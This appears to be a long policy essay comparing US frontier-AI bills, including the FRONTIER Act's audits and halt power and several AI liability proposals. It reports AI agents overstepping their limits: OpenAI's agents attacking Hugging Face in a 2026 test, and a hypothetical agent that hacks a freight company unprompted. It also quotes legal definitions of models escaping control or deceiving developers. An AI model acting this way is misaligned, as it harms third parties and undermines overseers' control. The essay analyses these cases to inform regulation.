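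The promise to pause development has been the hardest to keep. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in February 2026, dropped the company's unconditional pledge to pause if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A reasonable argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. But the revised pledge gives no protection in a close race, when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

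A company can have a published safety framework and still fail to isolate its agents properly during a test, as OpenAI did in July 2026, when its agents attacked Hugging Face. A law could stop developers from abandoning their promises at will, but finding mistakes that a company has missed takes outsiders with access to its systems. The federal bills therefore add auditors.

### From state laws to a House draft

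States were the first to turn these promises into legal duties. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but allows only 72 hours for incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan groups a third law, Illinois's SB 315, with these two as closely related frontier-safety statutes.

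On 4 June 2026 Trahan and Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, released a draft of the Great American AI Act. They said they wrote it together because only a bipartisan law would last, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026) explains that the draft would turn the leading state rules on transparency, auditing and whistleblower protection into national standards.

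Large developers would have to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks. They would report critical incidents to federal and state regulators within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there was an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Private auditors would inspect the developers twice a year, and CAISI would decide which auditors were qualified. A company that did not comply could owe up to $1 million a day, Lau and colleagues report.

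The draft also covered research funding, cybersecurity, schools and worker training, so as a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. The sponsors therefore split it into 11 bills, according to Saxena. The rules for frontier developers became the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced on 23 July. Obernolte promised developers "clear rules of the road" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and another sponsor, called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill only a first step.

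### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The bill sorts developers into three tiers by compute, revenue and spending. Any company that trains a model above the compute threshold must report critical incidents and publish a report on each new model by the day of release, covering its uses, its restrictions and the results of any tests for catastrophic risk. "Large" developers must also register, publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year. "Very large" developers must also submit to continuing review by an independent verification organisation.

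Much of the bill depends on its definition of catastrophic risk. According to the text published as the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), this is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

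- given help with a chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available
- carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escaped the control of its developer or user

The definition excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form and risks from lawful federal government activity. It also does not count a fall in share prices as property damage, so if a model set off a stock-market crash, investors' losses alone would not meet the definition.

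Suppose Harrow, the imaginary developer, is in the "large" tier. Before it starts training in January, it must file a statement naming its owners and contacts and pay a fee. This is registration, because the Commerce Department cannot reject Harrow on the grounds that its model is dangerous. It resembles a licence in that Harrow may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model without a current statement, and the fine for operating without one is $10,000 a day. Harrow then follows its own framework through training and testing, and on 1 October it releases the model with the required report, without asking for permission.

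Harrow may have nothing to report when a gang uses the model to break into a hospital in April. The critical incidents it must report are theft of a model's weights or tampering with them, harm from a catastrophic risk, loss of control of a model, and a model's deception of its own developer that materially raises catastrophic risk. An ordinary crime by a user fits none of these unless the damage reaches the catastrophic level.

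The attack on Hugging Face would probably count as loss of control, although the bill does not define that term. A developer would have 72 hours to report an incident once it knows enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred. OpenAI took about a week to trace the attack to its own agents and disclosed it a day later, so the deadline would have made almost no difference. Other provisions might have helped more. Large developers would have to send the government a summary of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months, and companies often use their most advanced models internally before anyone else has them.

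#### Who approves and pays the auditors

Large developers would choose and pay an auditor each year to establish whether they had substantially complied with their own frameworks. The auditor would need relevant expertise but no government approval. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the fee couldn't depend on the result. The company would then have to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days.

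Very large developers would also hire an independent verification organisation. The bill would require these auditors, but not the models, to have a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and explain its methods, including how it will keep them up to date. The Under Secretary would write the rules on conflicts of interest and on how auditors disclose their funding.

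The organisation must report at least every six months. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond to any recommendations, and the organisation has seven more days to judge whether that response is good enough. If the organisation finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

Under the bill, an auditing organisation would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out not to be adequately protected, unless it had identified the fault and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. That gives the auditor a strong reason to report faults in writing. But the developer picks the auditor and can presumably pick another one later, which gives the auditor a reason to be lenient. The bill would also protect licensed organisations from lawsuits over catastrophic harm unless the victim proved wilful misconduct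 that caused death or serious physical injury. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, would report every year on whether these organisations were still independent.

#### The power to stop a model

The halt power, new in the July text, would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary would first issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days. Before that, the developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger was too urgent. A final order would require written findings and last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only by making new findings.

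A company could ask the department for a hearing within ten days, and the Secretary would have to justify the order and decide within 30 days. No court could review a provisional order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds. An innocent company could lose up to 45 days of sales before a judge considered whether the order was justified. In return, the government could act before it had a complete case. Defying an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The maximum for most other breaches would be $1 million a day.

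The same section would bar federal officials, including the president, from using any other power to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would only partly address the Commerce Department's use of export controls against Anthropic in June. Officials could still use export controls for other reasons, such as keeping a useful hacking tool from foreign governments.

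| | Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | FRONTIER Act (July 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | Large developers publish and follow one; the Commerce Department may set minimum standards | Large developers publish and follow one; the Commerce Department must set minimum requirements |
| Audits | Twice a year, by auditors that CAISI approves | Yearly for large developers; continuing review by a licensed organisation for the largest |
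| Incident reports | 15 days, or 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours, plus a report to law enforcement within 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| Halt power | None | Provisional order of up to 45 days, then renewable orders of 90 days |
| Maximum penalties | $1 million a day | $1 million a day for most breaches; $10 million a day and ten years in prison for defying a halt order |
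| Whistleblowers | Protection from retaliation | No provision |
| State laws | Displaces laws that specifically regulate model development | Displaces new duties on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk |
| Sunset | State laws displaced for three years, unless Congress renews | None |

#### When the duties would begin

The bill would displace state laws before most of its own duties took effect. If it became law on 1 March 2027, the Under Secretary would have until late August to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks. Large developers would not have to publish a framework or hire an auditor until March 2028. The largest developers would also have to hire a verification organisation, starting a year after the first suitable organisation received its licence. The bill sets no deadline for granting that licence, and the duty would never begin if no firm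 qualified.

The clause on state laws has no such delay, so in the first year a developer could be free of California's requirement to publish a framework and not yet subject to the federal one. In a statement carried by Capitol Releases, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute called the bill the strongest federal proposal so far. But it wanted state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements were ready, which a one-sentence amendment could ensure.

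### Trahan's revision

In August Subramanyam pressed for the committee to debate and amend the bill in September and, after the Hugging Face attack, wanted to add rules on containing models, according to Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*. By mid-September Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November and a vote of the whole House in December. Then the Democrats won the midterms, which gave Trahan less reason to compromise with Republicans.

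On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill, but not its full text. The revision would preserve state laws that protect the public more than the federal law does, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, add that it would expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when a company uses AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. The July text already covers a company's internal use of its models, but has no specific rules for such development. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

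It may be hard to decide which state laws are more protective. Suppose a state required incident reports within 24 hours, but only from companies that sold models to the public. Its deadline would be stricter than the federal one, but its law would not cover incidents at a company that used its models only internally. A court might have to decide whether all, part or none of the state's law remained in force.

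### The labs' own proposals

Two of the companies that these rules would bind published their own designs in June 2026. Anthropic's, the Advanced AI Framework, led to a draft federal bill. According to Lau and colleagues, Amodei called for mandatory third-party testing that same month in a post responding to Trump's executive order. By the end of November he had gone further, and the legislative outline described earlier would let the government block unsafe models. Anthropic has therefore moved some way from audited commitments towards government approval.

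OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* relies more on government testers, who have classified knowledge that private firms lack, so it would depend heavily on CAISI's staffing. The FRONTIER Act draws on both approaches by having private organisations, licensed by a government office, do the assessments.

### What preemption is worth to a developer

Federal regulation can give developers protection from state rules that they would not have without it. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, says the industry wants one standard for all 50 states. He argues that conflicting rules are especially hard on small businesses (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

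The industry's figures for the patchwork of state AI laws cover more than the FRONTIER Act would displace. Broadband Breakfast reports that CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law. Those bills dealt with AI of every kind, while the Act would displace only state duties about catastrophic risk. Its sponsors name just three existing laws as targets. Schruers's example of a conflict was between laws that require websites to check users' ages and laws that restrict the data needed to do so. The Act would not resolve that conflict, because it would let states go on making rules to protect children.

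CCIA also estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from the faster AI adoption that CCIA assumes preemption would bring. The estimate is therefore a poor measure of what a frontier developer would save on compliance.

The savings today would probably be modest, because the existing state laws overlap so much. If one state allows 15 days to report an incident and another allows 72 hours, a company can meet both deadlines by reporting within 72 hours. It would still save on lawyers and duplicate paperwork, but those costs are small for a company that spends billions on training.

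Protection from future laws could be worth far more. Utah's HB 286 would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. It died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable", according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote it, plans to try again. The July version of the FRONTIER Act would block most of his bill. It would also stop states from requiring developers to get approval before training or releasing a model, if the requirement was meant to limit catastrophic risk. To avoid a licence, Harrow would then have to persuade only Congress.

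Trahan's revision would take most of that protection away. Harrow would still benefit where a state's law was weaker than the federal one, but California or New York could impose something stricter at any time. This is why people who agree about audits disagree about the form of preemption. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center wants Congress to match the strongest state protections, so that a single standard emerges without a broad ban on state laws. Developers would get much of the uniformity that way, but at a higher standard and with no guarantee that it would last.

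Many state legislators object to being shut out even temporarily. Fiefia was one of 203, from 42 states, who signed a letter against the three-year limit in the June draft. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said in December. His objection is stronger against the July bill, whose limits on the states never expire. But those limits are narrower, and they leave states free to regulate how businesses and individuals use AI and to apply their general laws on fraud, privacy and civil rights, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) explains. State protections for whistleblowers would probably survive too, since they are not among the three subjects the bill reserves for Congress.

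### Whether companies could write weak promises

A company that will be audited against its own promises has a good reason to make promises that are easy to keep. If Harrow promises to test for biological weapons "where appropriate", an auditor may find that it has kept its word even if it has run no serious test. Penalties can make this worse, because Harrow could lose $1 million a day for breaking a precise promise and can reduce that risk by keeping its promises vague.

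The sponsors first responded with government standards. The June draft would let the Secretary of Commerce set minimum standards for the quality of developers' plans. The July bill requires the Secretary to set them within 180 days and review them at least once a year. It also requires the verification organisations to judge whether the largest developers' frameworks are adequate, as well as whether the companies follow them. If Harrow grew into the top tier, an organisation that found its biological testing too vague could report this to Harrow and the government, and Harrow would have to publish at least a summary of the finding.

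This answers much of the objection for the largest companies, but less of it for the others. A "large" developer below the top tier needs only the yearly audit, which checks compliance. How strictly these companies are regulated therefore depends on the minimum requirements, and an administration that dislikes regulation could write weak ones. The requirements must cover nine topics, including cybersecurity and incident response, but they could be mostly procedural, because the bill refers to the developer's own risk thresholds and does not set any.

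The test of adequacy is also weaker than it sounds. Protection counts as adequate if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose Harrow were in the top tier and its model, as in the case for licensing, had a 1 per cent chance of causing $1 trillion of damage, or $10 billion of expected damage. If the expected benefits were $15 billion, the model would pass on a literal reading, even if six months' work costing $2 billion would remove the danger. Nobody can measure the benefits or the risk with much confidence, so two honest auditors could reach opposite conclusions about the same model.

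The bill itself also does not require a developer to follow its auditor's recommendations. The developer must explain its response, and the auditor's opinion of that response goes to the government. The Under Secretary's rules might make corrections compulsory in some circumstances. Otherwise, the government's main way to force a change on safety grounds is a halt order, which requires an imminent catastrophic risk, and a framework could be poor for years without creating one.

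Companies could also weaken their promises. Under the July bill, a large developer that makes a significant change to its framework must publish its reasons within 30 days. If that rule had been in force in February 2026, Anthropic could still have dropped its pledge to pause, as long as its new policy met the federal minimum. An independent organisation would have judged whether the new policy was adequate, but Anthropic would not have needed the organisation's consent to adopt it.

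## The case for liability in place of permission

A stranger injured by a developer's product can sue even if the developer wrote weak promises and passed its audit. Supporters of liability would rely mainly on the threat of such lawsuits. Harrow, the imaginary developer, could release any model without asking an official or hiring an auditor, but would have to pay for any damage the model did. Senator Hawley said of AI agents on 30 September that "at the end of the day, they're a product", according to MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*. He wants AI companies to follow the principle "if you break it, you pay for it".

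Liability would leave Congress with fewer difficult choices. It would not have to pick a compute threshold that better algorithms might soon make obsolete, or find scarce experts to staff a licensing office. A start-up whose models hurt nobody would pay no damages, and a large company would not pay less for being established. Capture would also be harder, because a company can court the same officials for years but would face a given jury only once. Liability also covers ordinary harms, such as the attack on a hospital that Harrow might not have to report under the FRONTIER Act.

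Liability also leaves the choice of safeguards to the company that knows the product best. Suppose a safeguard costs Harrow $1 million and cuts the chance of a $10 million accident from 20 per cent to 5 per cent, saving $1.5 million in expected damage. If Harrow expects to pay for accidents, it will buy the safeguard without being told to.

### One break-in under four rules

Marlow, an imaginary retailer, uses an agent built by Harrow to compare delivery prices. One freight company doesn't publish its prices. Nobody has told the agent to hack anything, but it breaks into the company's systems and corrupts its records, which costs the company $10 million.

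Under ordinary negligence law, the freight company would have to prove that Harrow owed it a duty to be careful, that Harrow did less than a reasonable developer would have done, and that this caused the loss. Harrow would show the jury its test results and argue that it had taken every sensible precaution. The freight company could also sue Marlow, perhaps for giving the agent more access than it needed. If Harrow and Marlow had both been careful, the freight company would bear the $10 million loss itself.

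In that case, the freight company must first prove that Harrow owed it a duty of care. Harrow might dispute this, since the two companies had never dealt with each other. A statute could settle the point by declaring that developers owe the public such a duty, but the freight company would still have to prove carelessness and causation. Some statutes also leave enforcement to the government, which may collect a fine while the victim gets nothing.

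Product liability depends on whether the agent was defective. The freight company might prove a defect by showing that Harrow could have built an agent that asked a person before entering an unfamiliar system, and that this would have prevented the break-in at a reasonable cost. Harrow would then pay, even if its staff had worked carefully. If the agent did have that check and Marlow had switched it off, Marlow might bear some or all of the blame. Lawyers often call these claims "strict liability" too, but the victim still has to prove a defect or an inadequate warning.

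Full strict liability requires only proof that Harrow's agent broke in and caused the loss. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, argues for applying this rule to frontier developers in *The Pros and Cons of California's Proposed SB-1047 AI Safety Law* (2024). The rule's main advantage over negligence is that it gives developers a reason to reduce the risk that remains after reasonable precautions. Once Harrow has bought the $1 million safeguard, it can probably defeat a negligence claim, so it has little reason to worry about the remaining 5 per cent chance of an accident. Under strict liability that chance still costs it $500,000 on average, so it might look for a better safeguard or decide not to sell the agent. The disadvantage is that Harrow would also pay for accidents nobody could have prevented, and might withhold a product that did far more good than harm.

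| Rule | What the freight company must prove | Who bears the $10 million if everyone was careful |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | A duty, carelessness, causation and loss | The freight company |
| Statutory duty of care | Carelessness, causation and loss, if the statute lets victims sue | The freight company |
| Product liability | A defect or inadequate warning, causation and loss | Harrow if the agent was defective, otherwise the freight company |
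| Strict liability | Causation and loss | Harrow |

Two further rules can change who pays. Under joint and several liability, the freight company can collect the whole sum from either company that shares the blame. If a court held Marlow 30 per cent responsible and Marlow went bankrupt, Harrow would owe Marlow's $3 million as well as its own $7 million. Courts in many states also refuse damages in such cases for purely financial losses. If the break-in had only interrupted the freight company's business, the company might recover nothing, even from a careless developer.

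### What victims can already do

Much of this law already applies to AI. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida allowed product liability claims to proceed against Character.AI over a chatbot that allegedly contributed to a young user's suicide, according to Faegre Drinker's *California’s Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act & More Developments* (2025). In a later case, St. Clair v. X.AI, a woman sued over sexualised images of her that a chatbot had made at other people's request. Like the freight company, she was not a party to the transaction. She brought negligence and strict product liability claims against the chatbot's creator and none of the users, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *How Will Courts Address Potential Liability Against AI Companies?* (2026).

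Section 230 probably won't protect the developers. Schonander and MacCarthy (2026), in *Congress Should Pass AI Law to Reassure the Public*, point out that the law covers what users say, whereas an AI company's own model helps produce its output. But none of these cases shows how a court would treat an agent that broke into a stranger's computers on its own initiative. Most of the liability bills in Congress are meant to settle such questions in advance.

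### The bills

The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products, so victims would not have to argue over whether software is a product or a service. The text published by the Senate Judiciary Committee sets no compute threshold in its definition of a covered product, so the bill would cover a start-up's chatbot as well as a frontier model. Victims, the US Attorney General and state attorneys general could sue in federal court for defective design, failure to warn or breach of an express warranty. Companies that deploy an AI system would be liable for harm if they misused it. Marlow only asked for prices, so the freight company's better claim would probably be against Harrow.

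Senator Blackburn's Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft of March 2026, would go further. According to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026), the bill would cover financial harm as well as injury and property damage, and impose joint and several liability. Victims would not have to prove that a better design existed if the actual design was "manifestly unreasonable". The design of an agent that hacks a company to find a delivery price might well meet that standard.

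Hawley's newer bill with Senator Chris Murphy, a Connecticut Democrat, deals directly with hacking. The AI Agent Accountability Act would make a developer criminally and civilly liable for failing to take reasonable safeguards if it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. An operator such as Marlow would be liable for knowingly running an agent that recklessly caused damage. Without the words "had reason to know", Harrow could protect itself by not testing its agents for hacking skills. A developer with reasonable safeguards would not be liable, so the standard is closer to negligence than to strict liability.

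Two House drafts address harm to third parties. Trahan's CLAIM Act, released on 7 October, would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers, according to *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026). The SAFE AI Act's sponsors first announced civil penalties, but their later discussion draft would also make developers liable for some unintended actions that their models take against third parties. The break-in at the freight company is an example of an unintended action, since neither Harrow nor Marlow wanted it. LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, also advises Congress to ensure that a person or company is legally responsible when a model acts without human oversight.

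The Senate negotiators' draft uses the language of liability but would work more like regulation. John Thune, the Republican majority leader, has been discussing it with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Developers would have a duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks, according to CNA's *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*, a Reuters report of 11 September. The negotiators also want to let the government block unsafe models from being released, and companies could challenge a decision in federal court. The Secretary of Commerce could demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test its products, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

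Neither report mentions a right for victims to sue, and a $10 million break-in falls far below the FRONTIER Act's $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe. The Senate bill might therefore do nothing for the freight company. It could even leave the company worse off, because the draft would stop states from enforcing their own laws on certain AI risks. Whether that would affect ordinary lawsuits depends on wording the negotiators had not published by mid-September. They had also not settled what "reasonable" would mean. Trump suggested he would not sign new rules for AI.

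### Shields for developers who follow a framework

Other proposals would give developers protection from lawsuits, which lawyers call a safe harbour, in return for safety measures. *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) calls this the "carrot" and ordinary lawsuits the "stick". Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed a safe harbour in the RISE Act of 2025, which would have shielded AI developers if they published information on their models' training and specifications, according to VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* (2025).

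The Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026) sets similar conditions at the state level. A developer would publish a safety protocol and a transparency report. It could instead agree to be bound by the European Union's safety requirements or sign a suitable agreement with a federal agency. The bill would stop applying if the federal government adopted overlapping requirements.

A safe harbour gives developers certainty, and may persuade them to disclose problems they would otherwise hide from future claimants. But if Harrow qualified for full protection and Marlow had been careful, the freight company would bear the $10 million loss. The protection is especially hard to defend if a developer can qualify by publishing a plan without showing that the plan is any good.

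A court could instead treat a good safety plan as evidence in the developer's favour. The *Product Liability Model Bill* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, lists a model's safety protocols, controls and testing before release among the factors that bear on whether it is defective. Harrow could point to strong testing, and the freight company could answer that the tests had missed an obvious danger. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that good documentation already reduces responsible developers' exposure to lawsuits, which would give them a reason to keep careful records even without a shield.

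Haykel's third option, the "net", would compensate victims from a fund without deciding who was at fault. The freight company would be paid sooner. But if every developer contributed the same amount, a careless one would have little reason to improve, so contributions would have to depend on risk.

### Where liability runs out

Harrow is worth $50 billion, so it could pay the damages from 5,000 break-ins like this one, but not from the $1 trillion disaster used to argue for licensing.

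The limit is lower for smaller companies. Two such break-ins would ruin a start-up worth $20 million, and if it was already close to failure, it would have little to lose by gambling on an unsafe product. But it would also find lawsuits harder to survive. Spending $2 million to defeat a weak claim would cost the start-up a tenth of its value, while Harrow would hardly notice the expense. The claim that liability falls equally on incumbents and entrants is therefore only partly right, because a poor company can avoid paying the part of a large judgment that exceeds its assets but is less able to afford a successful defense.

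#### Insurance

Congress could require developers to carry insurance, so that people harmed by a small company would be compensated even if the company could not pay. If a start-up had a 1 per cent chance each year of causing a $10 million loss, its annual premium would be $100,000 plus the insurer's costs and profit. The insurer might charge less if the company installed better safeguards. The insurer would then assess those safeguards, much as an auditor would, and could lose money if it misjudged them.

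Insurance works best when losses are frequent enough to measure and don't all happen at once. A new frontier model has almost no claims history, and thousands of businesses may use the same one. If one flaw cost 10,000 companies $10 million each, the total would be $100 billion, twice Harrow's value. Insurers would probably cap their coverage well below that or exclude such events.

Nuclear power has a similar problem. Under the Price-Anderson Act, first passed in 1957, American reactor owners must buy private insurance and contribute to a shared fund after a large accident, but the law caps what they owe. A comparable scheme for AI would compensate more victims, although the cap would leave the public to bear part of the worst losses. New firms would also have to pay premiums, which weakens the claim that liability adds no entry cost.

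#### Proof

The freight company can't win under any of the four rules unless it can show whose agent broke in. The company may see only an unfamiliar connection from a rented server. Even OpenAI, which had its own records, needed about a week to trace the Hugging Face attack. An outsider would have to identify the right company before it could ask a court for that company's records.

Causation would be even harder to prove if a terrorist used a model to help make a biological weapon. The developer could argue that the terrorist would have succeeded with a textbook or a rival's model. That defence becomes stronger as the leading models become more alike. Rules on incident reporting and record-keeping would help victims prove causation, but these are regulatory duties that a pure liability system would not impose.

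#### Models that anyone can download

Open-weight models weaken liability further. If Harrow published its model's weights, Marlow could run the agent on its own computers and keep the only records. A stranger could also remove the model's safeguards before using it. Harrow would have no revenue from either of them to offset the damage. Other open-weight developers might be university groups with few assets or companies in China. The AI LEAD Act would require foreign developers to appoint someone in the United States to receive lawsuits, which would make it easier to sue them but not necessarily to collect any damages awarded.

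The Future of Life Institute's two model bills differ on a developer's liability after someone else alters its model. The product liability bill would treat the developer as the manufacturer unless a third party had substantially altered the model. The strict liability bill, which covers only catastrophic harm, would keep developers of open-weight models liable for five years after release. Under that bill, Harrow could owe damages for a catastrophe caused by a stranger's altered copy in the fourth year, but nothing for the same catastrophe in the sixth. A longer period would allow more victims to be compensated but might deter developers from publishing weights at all, even for models that would have done little harm.

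### Combining liability with approval

Hawley, who makes much of the case for liability, also sponsors the bill that would require federal tests before a model goes on sale. Congress could pass both. Licensing could deal with disasters too large for any company to pay for, while lawsuits could deal with smaller harms, such as the freight company's $10 million loss. The strict liability proposal would leave existing claims and regulators' powers in place, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Strict Liability Model Bill One Pager* (2026). Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, wants new models to be certified and also supports liability and criminal penalties, Semafor reported.

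Liability and government review before release can also make up for each other's failures. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a framework that requires a government test before release but gives the tester no power to refuse. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could release the model anyway. The institute describes liability for severe harms, "with no blanket safe harbor", as the framework's backstop and the hardest part to define.

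Congress would have to decide what government approval means in court. Harrow would certainly tell a jury that federal experts had cleared its agent. In Riegel v. Medtronic (2008), the Supreme Court held that a federal law on medical devices barred many state-law claims over a device that had passed the government's strictest review. A similar clause in an AI licensing law would protect licence holders from many such claims. If Congress wanted both licensing and liability, it could say that approval is evidence of care but does not prevent a lawsuit.

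The audit bills already combine liability with regulation to some extent, because the Great American AI Act draft and the FRONTIER Act both leave general state law in place. If either became law, the freight company could probably still bring an ordinary negligence claim. Its case might be stronger, because a published audit could show that Harrow had known about the fault.

### Whether the labs prefer audits because they are cheaper

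Some critics think the leading labs ask for audits to avoid liability. In a September 2026 column on the conservative site Townhall, Erick Erickson argues that Amodei called for third-party audits in his essay on pacing but did not mention product liability. Erickson says audits are a fixed cost that a large company can easily absorb, whereas liability grows with what a product does and would cost Anthropic more. He disclosed that Claude, Anthropic's model, wrote almost all of the column. The argument may still be sound, but a model's agreement with its user is not evidence about Anthropic's motives.

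The reasoning about costs is partly sound, because a $2 million audit would take 0.02 per cent of the revenue of a company earning $10 billion but 10 per cent of the revenue of one earning $20 million. However, the FRONTIER Act would not require the smaller company to hire an auditor unless it crossed the bill's thresholds. A company such as Anthropic might well prefer audits to liability if it had to choose, since one $10 million judgment would cost as much as five such audits.

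The available evidence doesn't show that Anthropic is trying to make that exchange. The company's draft federal bill requires testing, published safety plans, outside evaluation and incident reports, and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) doesn't list liability among the bill's duties. But the state laws that the draft would override concern disclosure, evaluation and incident reporting. On that description, the freight company could still sue Anthropic for negligence.

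Safety bills also often leave out liability. California's SB 53 "does not impose any new liability" for harms caused by AI systems, according to the office of Senator Scott Wiener, the Democrat who wrote it. Trahan put her liability proposal in a separate bill from the FRONTIER Act. The omission of liability from Amodei's essay or Anthropic's draft is therefore weak evidence of a wish to escape lawsuits.

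Amodei has also asked for measures that could burden Anthropic much more than an audit, such as the blocking power and the waiting period in his November outline. Common Dreams reported that he said Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. A company that wanted only the least burdensome regulation would be unlikely to ask for such measures, though it might accept them if they also slowed its rivals. The labs' statements to legislators about the AI LEAD Act or SB 3444 would be better evidence of their views on liability, because those bills would directly change what an injured person could recover.

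## The case that the rules would create a cartel

Free-market critics say federal rules would help the leading labs slow down together, save money and stop new companies from overtaking them. Several call this a cartel. Erick Erickson's complaint that audits suit Anthropic better than lawsuits is part of the same charge.

David Sacks has made the charge most directly. He was the White House AI and crypto czar until March 2026 and now chairs the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). In September Amodei urged the industry to "pace the frontier", and Altman agreed. Sacks told them to "go ahead" in a 13 September post on X, which Townhall reprinted in *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026). He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI have a duopoly at the frontier, so they can slow down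 whenever they like. He accused them of wanting antitrust law suspended so that they could "form a cartel", and told them to stop asking for an approval process that would override product liability.

The charge is older than the current bills. Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist whose firm invests in AI start-ups, argued in his 2023 essay *Why AI Will Save the World* that some AI executives wanted regulation because it would shelter them from start-ups and open-source projects, and he too used the word cartel. In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. Anthropic had just become the only major AI company to publicly support California's SB 53. A month later Anthropic warned of a cyberattack that used AI, and Yann LeCun, then Meta's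 chief AI scientist, took the warning as an attempt to turn legislators against open-source models. Fortune (2025) reported that he told Senator Chris Murphy, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture."

### Stigler's theory and Yandle's bootleggers

The critics borrow their theory from two American economists. In "The Theory of Economic Regulation" (1971), George Stigler argued that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for that industry's benefit rather than the public's.

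Stigler's argument starts with who has an incentive to organise. If a rule costs 300 million Americans $3 each a year and five companies share the $900 million, each company gains $180 million. That is enough to pay for many lobbyists and campaign donations, whereas no one would hire a lobbyist to save $3. Stigler took this step from the economist Mancur Olson, according to ProMarket (2021).

Stigler listed control over the entry of new rivals and help against substitute products among the benefits an industry may seek. He wrote that butter producers, for example, wanted to suppress margarine. Critics such as LeCun see open-weight models as the substitute that established AI labs want to suppress.

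Later scholars have qualified the theory. ProMarket lists overclaiming first among the weaknesses of Stigler's article, and Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, note that the article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture". In the economist Sam Peltzman's less absolute version, which Conversable Economist (2022) summarises, a rule can improve health or safety on balance and still burden small firms more than large ones. This version suits the AI debate better, because a rule could both address a real danger and protect incumbents, so evidence of one does not rule out the other.

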